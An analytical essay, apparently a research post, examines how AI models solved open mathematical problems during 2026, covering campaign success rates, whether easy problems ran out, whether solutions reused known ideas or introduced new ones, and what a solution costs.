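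The rumour turned out to be about work by Levent Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster on a version of the Euler problem. According to Scientific American, OpenAI says it solved its own version by totally different means. The magazine also reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the method. OpenAI denied this and wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it became public.

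Results from the following month suggest that most problems do not need thousands of agents. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October release to the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to Leech and colleagues, each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average. But OpenAI said that its strongest result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function did not come from the standard procedure. A single agent may therefore be enough for many open problems but not for the hardest ones.

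*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared independent agents, one large team and several teams working in parallel. The parallel teams did best, and their advantage over independent agents grew with the budget. Working together improved the average result, and running several teams kept the results varied enough that picking the best one still helped. But the experiment had only 10 or 11 team runs per task, and its statistical model is only a rough guide when many attempts fail, as they do on open problems.

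*Maestro* (2026) tested a system that coordinates planners, provers and judges to write formal proofs. On problems of medium difficulty, one coordinated run was more reliable and cost less than three independent runs of a plain agent combined. The system used more computing on harder problems, where coordination might matter most, but the experiment did not include a plain agent for comparison on those problems.

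## Have success rates fallen from one campaign to the next?

If search used up easy problems faster than models improved, each campaign should solve a smaller share of its list than the one before. That seems to have happened between January and March 2026. Since then the share has mostly risen, but the campaigns also differ in almost every other way. In the table, a dash marks a missing figure.

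| Date | Model | List | Budget | Tried | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Various AI tools (log kept by Ivanisvili and Seven) | Erdős problems | – | – | 1–2% |
| January 2026 | Google DeepMind's system | Erdős problems listed as open | – | 700 | 4 (0.6%), plus 9 forgotten solutions |
| By March 2026 | Leading models, in three separate sweeps | All open Erdős problems | – | About 600 per sweep | 0 |
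| May 2026 | Google DeepMind's proof agent | Erdős statements in Lean | – | 353 | 9 statements (2.5%) |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra, before release | Problems open for ten years or more | About $200 per result | Undisclosed | 10 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, before release | Bloom's 68 hard conjectures | $300 and 72 hours | 68 | 2 (3%) |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | The same 68 | The same | 68 each | 0 |
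| October 2026 | OpenAI's internal model | Open problems from many fields | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result | About 4,000 | 372 (9%), about 234 of them in full (6%) |

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026), the successes in the January log were concentrated among the easier problems. The three sweeps that Tao described in March found nothing new, as would be expected if earlier searches had used up the easier problems and the models had changed little.

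The May campaign is harder to score. Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran their agent on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had written in Lean by then. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these included separate parts of one problem and variants of differing strength. The agent settled nine statements from seven problems, but it unambiguously solved only four of those problems (26, 125, 152 and 846). It settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138. The answer to the seventh, problem 741, depends on the meaning of "density".

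### Why the rows are hard to compare

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, argues that testing a claim about AI's mathematical ability requires specifying the AI tools, the expense, the amount of human supervision, the research tasks and the success rate. Most public evidence omits several of these details. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often do not disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much people helped or how close the solution was to earlier work. Adamczewski and Bloom add that researchers seldom try different models on the same problems.

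The success rate for the August row is unknown because OpenAI had tried other major problems without success and did not publish how many. Ten solutions would be a success rate of 50% if it had tried 20 problems, but only 1% if it had tried 1,000. There is little reason to doubt that the ten results are correct, since OpenAI released Lean proofs for all of them and Quartz (2026) reports that the proofs had no gaps.

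The choice of list can matter just as much. The first round solved 1.15% of the pool of 1,000 problems. If the searcher had somehow left out the 800 hopeless problems, the same model would have solved the same 11.5 problems out of 200, or 5.75%. A rise from 1% to 6% could therefore come entirely from a better choice of problems. A harder list can also hide an improvement. Bloom picked his 68 conjectures for their apparent difficulty, so Astra's 3% on them probably reflects more ability than 1–2% on the whole Erdős list. But the 3% is based on only two successes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%.

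What counts as solved depends on how a campaign treats contamination, the overlap between a solution and earlier literature. Google DeepMind's campaign on 700 problems has a success rate of 0.6% if only new solutions count and 1.9% if forgotten published solutions also count. Some cases fall between these two categories. In January, Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős Problem 281, in number theory. Tao thought this was perhaps the clearest case so far of AI solving an open problem. The Decoder reports that earlier proofs may have influenced the model's answer, though Tao found its proof "rather different" from them.

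First Proof avoids several of these difficulties, and Tao singles it out for that reason. Each round uses new problems, so earlier rounds cannot have used up the easy ones. Four systems together solved seven of ten problems in the second round, and a single system solved nine of ten in October. This looks like improvement, but two sets of ten problems can easily differ enough in difficulty to explain the rise.

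### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company sorted them into 372 groups and had given the model about 4,000 problems. The problem count answered one of Tao's complaints, since the August announcement had not included one.

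According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups (about 234) and special cases for another 27% (about 100). About 9% of the problems posed led to some result, and about 6% to a full solution.

The full solutions are not necessarily the most important results. One 199-page paper concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2. The paper proves only that none has real part above 7/8, but nobody had previously excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width. In computer science and combinatorics, the selection in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a method of multiplying n-by-n matrices in roughly n^(9/4) steps and a counterexample about periodic tilings in three dimensions.

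OpenAI warned in the repository's notes that some of the results without a Lean proof "could have issues", and it withdrew three preprints a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs by 10 October, and Leech and colleagues regard this as normal for research mathematics.

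The withdrawals are a small fraction of the total, but they show that one error in a release like this can affect several results. One of the best-known results is the solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so a mistake in either could invalidate it.

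Even so, errors are unlikely to remove the increase since January. If every result without a complete Lean proof were wrong, the 156 with one would still be 3.9% of the problems posed. Under this very harsh assumption, the share of full solutions could be lower, because some of the 156 may be special cases.

The other blanks in Tao's form are only partly filled. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's work for only ten results, so it is hard to judge how much people contributed to the rest. The three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing is an average over results and excludes computing spent on failures. The 9% is a share of problems, which equals the single-attempt success rate only if the model made one attempt at each.

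### The same 68 conjectures

A fixed list of problems removes much of this uncertainty. Of Epoch AI's 68 conjectures, GPT-6 Astra solved two and the four older models solved none. From the totals alone, this difference could be luck.

Luck is an unlikely explanation, because Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt. Even if its true success rates were only 60% and 50%, a model with the same rates would fail both problems 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5), and four such models would all fail both only 0.2% of the time. Astra was therefore almost certainly better at these two problems than the older models, although part of its advantage may come from writing Lean better. So at least two problems that older models could rarely or never solve became easy with a new model.

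Astra's extra attempts brought the total solved to five. By 29 October, the date of the latest count on Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems on the list. OpenAI's October release accounted for many of these. Bloom estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August.

The 25% of conjectures solved (17 of 68) is not comparable with Astra's 3% success rate, because the page includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and nobody knows how many attempts they took. The number is still informative because Astra had failed at least once on each of the twelve conjectures that others solved, and at least twice on five or more of them. Others solved 12 of the remaining 63, or 19%, within about two months, although this remainder should have yielded less than the original list if depletion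 were the main influence.

More attempts might explain some of that. Astra's average success rate on the 56 conjectures it repeatedly failed to solve could be as high as about 1.7%. At that rate, five solutions would take about 300 further attempts. At $1,400 per attempt, that would cost about $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI.

But a better model is the likelier explanation, because Dent reports that most results in the October release came from one prompt to one agent. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* that OpenAI described the model behind the release, the same one that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, as more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

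The list will be less useful for the next comparison. Later models may learn published solutions in training, so Adamczewski and Bloom propose to drop conjectures solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. That keeps the test fair, but it removes the problems that turned out to be easiest. A new model could score 0% on the remaining 51 and still be better than Astra, so anyone who follows the headline score from year to year could mistake the effect of the filtering for a decline in ability. Rerunning the older models on the shorter list would avoid that mistake.

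### A year of the Erdős list

Willems tracked the whole Erdős list over a longer period, comparing dated copies of the database from September 2025 to 17 October 2026 and counting how many existing problems changed to "resolved" each month. There were 80 such changes from October to January, 57 from February to May and 34 from June to September, so the monthly average fell from 20 to 8.5.

A shrinking list does not explain the fall, because Bloom kept adding problems, and the number unresolved was 640 at the start and 645 at the end. Models also improved a great deal over the year. Taken at face value, these figures are the best evidence that the easier problems have run out faster than models have improved, at least on this list.

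The monthly counts come in bursts. They drop from 28 in October 2025 to 3 in November, then climb to 21 in December and 28 in January, when people were trying GPT-5.2 Pro on the list. February and March had 8 each, April had 22, May had 19, and June had 3. This pattern could come from new models that each make a limited number of problems solvable, from a few enthusiasts working through the list when they have time, or from a maintainer who updates it in batches. Willems warns that the dates track database updates and that we can't tell from a model's release date whether the model helped.

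Those dates can be misleading. OpenAI published its results on 6 October, including solutions to many of Epoch AI's conjectures, but by 17 October the database had recorded no changes to "resolved" that month. Of September's 14 changes, 13 had appeared by the 9th, and only problem 547 changed status in the next 38 days.

Checking causes part of the delay. Tao writes that by August, sites such as the Erdős database held dozens of submitted AI-generated proofs. In a substantial number of cases, no expert had volunteered to vouch for the proof, and some submitters admitted that they were not qualified to do so. When solutions arrive faster than experts can read them, the number accepted depends on the experts' time as much as on the models' ability.

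The early counts, by contrast, are probably too high, because they include old solutions that had only just been rediscovered. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that AI had solved ten Erdős problems, but mathematicians had already solved them in forgotten papers. Each old solution can add to the count only once. Since the early counts are too high and the latest ones too low, the real decline must be smaller than the recorded one, and there may have been none.

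### Have the famous problems held out longer?

Tao's and Bloom's early accounts of depletion both suggested that AI would solve the obscure problems and leave the famous ones. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tested a similar claim by ranking open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of papers in zbMATH Open, the main index of mathematical literature. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four.

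Binder then compared problems of different ranks. To get a yearly rate, he divided the number solved by the number of problems and by the length of the period in years. The last column below shows how many of the 95 solutions since May each group would have contributed if rank had made no difference.

| Rank by mentions | Yearly rate, 1975–2025 | Solved since May 2026 | Yearly rate since May 2026 | Expected if rank made no difference |
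|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% | 3.2 |
| 11–30 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% | 6.3 |
| 31–100 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% | 22.2 |
| 101–300 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% | 63.3 |

The results for the two larger groups are almost exactly what chance would produce. The top ten did better than expected and the next twenty did worse, but gaps of this size are common in groups so small. If rank made no difference, five or more of the top ten would still be solved about 18% of the time. Binder acknowledges that some of the proofs may be flawed, but several errors would not change the overall pattern.

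The problems ranked 101–300 did not fall much faster than the top thirty, although they should have if fame tracked difficulty and search solved the easiest problems first. Leech and colleagues report a similar pattern in the October release, which included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems in a ranking made by AI models. That is a rate of at least 18%, since OpenAI may not have posed all 500. The other 3,500 or so problems produced 282 results, a rate of about 8%. OpenAI may have been more willing to publish a special case of a famous problem than of an obscure one, which would explain some of the difference but gives little reason to think the famous problems were harder.

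Search might also solve some types of problem before others. Over the summer, some mathematicians speculated that language models were mainly good at finding counterexamples. If so, search might run out of false conjectures and then stall. Binder found that explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of the human ones in the past decade. Disproofs of all kinds made up a third of both. Counterexamples also made up about a fifth of the October release (78 of 372).

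The easy problems could still be running out. If they were scattered at random among the famous and obscure problems in the pool of 1,000, search would solve the same share of each group. A ranking by fame would then show no trend, even though each round would need more search per solution than the last. Binder's figures count against the idea that the hard core consists of the famous problems, but there could still be a hard core that includes both famous and obscure ones.

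Fame is probably a poor measure of difficulty. Mathematicians mention a problem often when many other results depend on it or when it belongs to a large field, and neither makes it hard. From 1975 to 2025, people solved about 1% of problems a year at every rank. They presumably worked harder on the famous ones, which suggests that those took more effort per solution. The same may be true of AI, since OpenAI used thousands of times as many tokens on Navier–Stokes as on a typical October result. If a searcher gave every problem the same budget, the most famous ones might well take the longest to solve.

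The ranking also leaves out most of the problems that the early argument was about. All 300 are prominent enough for mathematicians to name them in titles and abstracts, whereas hardly anybody had mentioned the many obscure problems on the Erdős list. Search may well have solved the easiest of those obscure problems first, then moved on to better-known ones whose difficulty has little to do with their rank.

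Erdős Problem 1 illustrates how poorly a problem's reputation can predict its difficulty. It asks how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if every selection from them has a different sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on) have this property, and Erdős conjectured that no set could do better by more than a constant factor. Adamczewski and Bloom trace the question to 1931 and think it is probably the one that had been open longest. Astra disproved the conjecture with an argument from linear algebra, while 56 younger or less celebrated conjectures on the same list remained unresolved after all of Epoch AI's attempts.

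## Does search find new ideas or reuse known ones?

Astra disproved Erdős Problem 1 with linear algebra, a subject older than the problem. How long search can keep producing such results depends partly on where the solutions come from. They can come from retrieval, where the search finds an already published solution; from recombination, where it combines known techniques in a way nobody had tried on the problem; or from a new idea, which is a concept or method that other people then use.

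### How each kind of solution runs out

Retrieval of known solutions runs out soonest, because a list of problems labelled open has a limited number of forgotten solutions and each can be found only once. Google DeepMind's campaign on 700 Erdős problems found nine, or 1.3% of the list. Once searchers have combed the literature, a larger budget will retrieve almost nothing more.

Combining known techniques yields results for longer than applying them one at a time, because there are far more combinations than techniques. A thousand techniques form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, though most of these are useless for any given problem. If a search tries the most promising combinations first, its returns will fall gradually. Each solution will take more attempts if the remaining problems need three or four techniques together.

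A new idea adds combinations that no earlier search could have tried. With 1,000 existing techniques, one more forms 1,000 new pairs and 499,500 new triples. Some problems in the pool with p = 0 would then become solvable, even for the same model. If search often produced new ideas, its returns might not fall at all. A search that only recombined old ones would eventually need new techniques from people, or better models that could handle longer combinations.

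### Forgotten papers and borrowed theorems

The best-known case of retrieval began in October 2025. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was looking through Bloom's website and thought Problem 339 seemed too straightforward to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

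Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems, but it had found all ten solutions in the existing literature. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Live in the Future, and Weil deleted his post. By February 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, still mostly by searching the literature. The Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers recalled in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) that people could at first laugh off such results.

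Finding a known result can still take some insight. Google's Gemini found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that had settled Problem 1089 without the author realising it. A search for the problem's name would have missed the remark.

A search can also reach a known answer without looking it up. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly, and an automatic scorer keeps the versions that produce the best mathematical constructions. On more than 50 problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. That November, Tao and colleagues reported a larger test on 67 problems, which also produced mostly matches and some improvements.

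The 20% is a poor measure of originality, because some of the known constructions may already be the best possible. It is also out of date. One of AlphaEvolve's improvements multiplies two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method. Applied recursively to n-by-n matrices, it takes about n^2.79 steps. Other methods had already reached about n^2.37, and OpenAI's October 2026 release lowered this to roughly n^2.25.

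Problem 281, which Neel Somani solved with GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, is close to the border between retrieval and recombination. It concerns an infinite list of whole numbers. For each number in the list, we choose a remainder and delete every integer that leaves that remainder when divided by the number. Suppose this deletes almost all integers, whichever remainders we choose. The problem is to determine whether some fixed number of entries from the start of the list is then enough to delete, say, 99% of integers for every choice of remainders.

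The model proved that the answer is yes, using ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. A reader of Bloom's site then noticed that the answer also follows quickly from two much older theorems. Erdős had apparently missed this, although he co-authored one of them. No paper had stated the answer, so the model did not simply retrieve it. But anyone who combined the two theorems could have solved the problem easily, and the model's different proof also used well-known tools.

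### A route that specialists had not taken

In April 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, gave Erdős Problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro. The problem dates from 1966 and concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another. The question is whether the sum of 1/(a log a) over all numbers a in such a set can be noticeably greater than 1 when all the numbers are very large. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University had earlier shown that the sum cannot be much above 1.4.

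Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that specialists who had tried the problem started by translating it into probability theory. GPT-5.4 Pro left it in its original form and used the von Mangoldt function Λ, a standard tool for studying primes. Λ(q) equals log p if q is a positive power of a prime p, and zero otherwise. For any positive whole number n, the values of Λ at the divisors of n add up to log n.

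A random walk shows why this helps, although the model did not describe it that way. The ratios Λ(q)/log n add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities for stepping from n to n/q. If the walk starts from a suitably chosen, extremely large random number, its chance of landing on a particular large number a is close to 1/(a log a). Each number on the walk divides the one before it, so the walk can land on at most one member of a primitive set. The sum of 1/(a log a) over a primitive set of large numbers therefore cannot be much more than 1, which answers the question.

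The proof was less than a page long. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Lichtman thought it worthy of "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of perfect proofs. Lichtman compared it to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of their tastes and habits. The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt, who had been unimpressed by earlier AI solutions, called this one "reasonably interesting".

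Problem 1196 is a clear case of recombination, since the von Mangoldt function dates from the nineteenth century. It also shows that a successful combination can be short and simple. Experts had started from a different place, so a search that tried a few unusual starting points as well as the usual one could find what they had missed. There may be many more such problems, but the experts in each field have a limited number of habits to overcome.

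### The unit distance problem

Erdős conjectured in 1946 that n points in the plane can have only slightly more than n pairs at distance 1, at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The best proven upper bound was proportional to n^(4/3) and dated from 1984. A month before OpenAI announced a disproof, Bloom put the conjecture on a list of his ten favourite Erdős problems, partly to show that Erdős problems were not all trivial. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that it was the only discrete geometry problem on the list.

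OpenAI's model found a counterexample by building the points from number fields of growing degree. These fields were well known in algebraic number theory, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem. The number theorist Will Sawin wrote that it had not been obvious to anyone why a key change in the construction would work. Gowers said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. Arul Shankar of the University of Toronto thought the paper showed that models could have "original ingenious ideas".

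Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard University, who also wrote a commentary on the proof, was more doubtful that the problem needed much originality. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, she suggested that the experts who studied the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same amount of time looking for one. They had not looked because they believed the conjecture.

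Wood may well be right, although people easily overestimate how quickly they would have found something once they have seen it. Similar expectations can hold models back. Kevin Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make the problem sound easier than it was. If expectations are the main obstacle, searchers can clear a backlog of false conjectures by asking for a disproof as often as a proof, but that backlog will also run out.

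But within weeks of this disproof, other mathematicians had adapted its method to the sum-product conjecture and to problems in computer science. The disproof recombined old ingredients, and the combination became a new idea once others started using it. A solution can be both a recombination and a new idea, because recombination describes how it came about, while whether it is a new idea depends partly on what happens afterwards.

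### A zero-free strip for the zeta function

The same is true of the best-known result in OpenAI's October 2026 release, the proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Earlier proofs had excluded zeros only from a region that narrows higher up the complex plane. Tim Santens, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), wrote that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction".

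The proof is about the Möbius function μ(n), which is 0 if a square greater than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The more closely the positive and negative values cancel, the further left the zeros of the zeta function must lie. The model placed a sum of Möbius values in a larger family of sums and used a known identity to turn μ into cubic Gauss sums. These are sums of complex numbers defined using remainders of cubes, and they are the coefficients of a highly symmetric function called the cubic theta function.

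This gives two ways to calculate the same average. One uses the symmetry of the theta function and shows that the average is small. The other separates out a main term containing 1/L, where L is a close relative of the zeta function. Comparing the two shows that 1/L stays finite wherever the real part of its input is above 7/8. L has no zeros there, because a zero would make 1/L infinite.

Many of the tools in OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis came from work on another problem. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had developed some of them to settle a nineteenth-century puzzle about cubic Gauss sums. In Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, Dunn says he had not expected to see them used in this proof. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis.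 What Happens Now?* (2026), he calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had long expected that such a result would need new concepts.

*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of methods in the October release, classifies the proof as "combination, leaning new". The survey's initial search found no earlier work that used the symmetry of the cubic theta function to bound sums of Möbius values. Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, was surprised because he thought nobody had imagined proving a result this strong without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

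Other people began using the method within days. Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, adjusted its parameters. One of them, ℓ, measures the total length of certain products of primes in the argument, and the proof excludes zeros with real part above

B = 11/12 − ℓ/4.

OpenAI's model chose ℓ = 1/6, which gives 7/8. Liu first increased ℓ by a deliberately cautious 1/10,000, which lowers B by 1/40,000. He then adjusted more of the parameters and lowered B twice more.

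| Result | Date | No zeros with real part above |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main proof | 6 October 2026 | 0.875 |
| Liu, first improvement | 10 October 2026 | 0.874975 |
| Liu, second improvement | 10 October 2026 | 0.87495707 |
| Liu, third improvement | 10 October 2026 | 0.87495702 |
| Alpöge, Riemann hypothesis | 20 November 2026 | 0.5 |

Liu's three steps together covered about 0.01% of the distance from 7/8 to 1/2. The gains from this one method had shrunk almost to nothing. Liu also proved that no choice of parameters could do better with the same set of estimates, so going further required a different estimate or method.

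Others adapted the method. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026) gives a version based on a different number field and excludes only zeros with real part above 599/600. Its human author had the idea, and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof. Thorner (2026), in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, followed the strategy of related work on another problem to find a zero-free strip for every number field. The AI system AxiomProver generated the proofs and checked them in Lean. Judged by later use, the zeta proof contained a new idea, even though specialists recognised nearly all its parts.

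### Are models mainly good at counterexamples?

After OpenAI announced its ten results in August 2026, people started to wonder whether models were mainly good at finding counterexamples. Many of the most famous results were counterexamples, including those that disproved the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures. One online discussion, titled *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, quotes a mathematician's account of a machine-found counterexample that answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's in algebraic geometry.

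Counterexamples may suit models better than proofs, which have to cover every case. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, a counterexample requires only a single object, and the searcher can keep guessing until one works.

Gowers (2026) examined the idea in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* and was not convinced, partly because "counterexample" is hard to define. Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond some point is the sum of three primes. Formally, this disproves the claim that no such point exists, yet nobody would call the theorem a counterexample, because finding the point is not the interesting part. Mathematicians also tend to reserve the word for objects that contradict something they had good reason to believe. Few experts had strongly believed that every group was sofic (roughly, that finite permutations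 can approximate it), so Gowers thought it more natural to call OpenAI's non-sofic group an example.

Gowers suspected that models' real advantages were broad knowledge and speed. Models can try many fairly ordinary ideas until one works, which is a good way to find certain kinds of example. People are slower, but they can compensate with what he calls a "nose", the ability to tell early whether an approach is promising. In his conversations with ChatGPT, it often wrote that it had reduced a problem to a narrower one, but after five such claims there was still no obvious progress.

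The ability to recognize promising steps matters more as arguments get longer. If each step offers ten options, a three-step argument has 1,000 possible routes, which a fast searcher can try one by one. An eight-step argument has 100 million, but a searcher who can discard all but the best two options at each step has to try only 256. On Gowers's account, then, the problems that remain hardest for search are those with long arguments and many plausible but wrong steps, whether the answer is a proof or a counterexample.

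Work on the zeta function that August fits Gowers's description. Anthropic reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed before finding a new bound on the zeros. Gowers did not think the limitation would necessarily last and expected models to keep improving quickly.

Binder's later count does not support the counterexample theory, since counterexamples made up a fifth of AI solutions and a quarter of human ones. Still, even if a third of solutions are normally disproofs, four famous ones in a row, as in August, would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, although people picked these examples after noticing the pattern. Companies may also have publicised counterexamples sooner because they are often easier to check and explain. Since then, models have proved general statements as famous as any of the conjectures they disproved, most notably the Riemann hypothesis.

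Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) divides AI results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The two can overlap, as they did in the unit distance disproof, and neither is obviously inferior to what people do.

### Human recombination

Mathematicians reuse techniques all the time, and nobody holds it against them. In his reaction to the October release, Roman Sauer described a favourite trick of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory. He had used it successfully in several unexpected places. OpenAI's model used the same trick, and two papers based on it, to solve two problems that Sauer thought could not be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

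Gowers's example of a truly new idea is the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how large a set of points in a certain finite space can be if no three lie on a line. The method surprised him completely, greatly improved on earlier bounds and led to a flurry of further work. If a model produced something as surprising, he would be confident that models had caught up with people at finding new ideas. But Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt each found the cap-set proof by adapting an argument that three other mathematicians had published earlier that month about a closely related problem. That argument used polynomials and elementary linear algebra.

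Opinions about originality also change as people read a proof more closely. Gowers noticed that experts were often amazed at first, then decided that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable specialist could have found it with a small hint. Henry Yuen had a similar early reaction to the solution of his problem about repeated quantum games. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that the proof starts where his own paper stopped and gets further with tricks that specialists in another field probably already knew.

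Such judgements have some value, but they tend towards the conclusion that a proof recombines known ideas. Experts understand a proof by relating it to what they already know, so the better they understand it, the more familiar it looks. Hardly anyone examines celebrated human proofs with the same suspicion. A fairer test would be to give experts a mix of unlabelled human and AI proofs and ask them to identify the new parts.

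### Signs that would separate the cases

An earlier paper containing the solution is the best evidence that a model reused a known idea, and it settles the question. Failing to find such a paper is weaker evidence that the idea is new, since some forgotten solutions to Erdős problems took months or years to find. A model may also have learned an idea from an obscure paper that nobody thinks to check. Gowers suggests testing weaker models, partly shielded from the mathematical literature, on problems designed to show what they can work out for themselves.

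Later use is better evidence of a new idea, provided that people use the method and not only the theorem. *A conditional bound $\Lambda\le0.13963$ for the de Bruijn--Newman constant* (2026) assumes the 7/8 result and explicitly does not examine its proof, so it would have worked just as well if that proof had contained nothing new. The constant is zero if the Riemann hypothesis is true, so Alpöge's proof made the bound obsolete within weeks.

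*Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), by contrast, changes a step inside OpenAI's argument so that the products of primes can be longer. The author had the idea and used an AI system to develop parts of the proof. This is stronger evidence that the method is useful. But follow-up papers are weaker evidence than they used to be, because AI has made them much easier to write. When a follow-up took months, its existence showed that somebody thought the method was worth the effort. Liu's paper, which had help from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude, appeared four days after the release. Uses in distant fields, like those of the unit distance method in computer science, are more convincing than small improvements to the same bound.

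New questions are the most demanding sign of a new idea. A good concept lets people ask things they could not have stated before, whereas solving an existing problem may produce only an answer. Nicholas Williams, another mathematician who responded to the October release, pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. In May, François Charton of the start-up AxiomMath thought that building theories was still "completely out of reach" for AI. The unit distance and zeta proofs have led to new questions, but these are mostly about how far the proofs' methods extend, and people chose many of the questions.

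The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case to classify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the longtime AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that people had named this problem in advance as a test, whereas AI's earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The proof is therefore good evidence of what search can achieve. It is much weaker evidence of originality, because Alpöge released it as computer code rather than as a conventional paper, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities have confirmed that the proof is correct, but mathematicians will need to extract the argument from the code before they can tell how much of it is new.

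## What a solution costs and when another attempt is worth buying

Published costs for a single AI solution range from less than $10 to more than $40 million. The range is this wide because some problems take far more computing than others and because people use the word "cost" for four different amounts.

### Four meanings of cost

One measure of a solution's cost is the price of the successful run alone. The average cost per solution also includes failed runs, and the marginal cost is the price of one more solution. The full cost adds the work of choosing the problem, checking the proof and writing it up.

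The successful run can cost far less than the average cost per solution. At a 3% success rate, a company that reports only the cost of its successful runs leaves out 97% of its total spending, if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones.

OpenAI put the cost of the ten results of August 2026 at about $2,000, or $200 each, using the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra, which found the results, later went on sale at about twice those rates, so the total at Astra's prices would be nearer $4,000. OpenAI's wording refers to all ten results together, though Willison took the $2,000 as the cost of each. OpenAI did not disclose the number of failures. Counting them, the average cost per result at Sol's rates could be $400 if OpenAI solved half the problems it tried, or $20,000 if it solved 1%.

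Adamczewski and Bloom's estimate of $10,000 per solution includes failures but counts every attempt at the nominal $300. Based on actual spending, the benchmark run cost about $12,000 for each of the three conjectures Astra settled, including the one that went over the limit, and further attempts cost over $90,000 per new solution.

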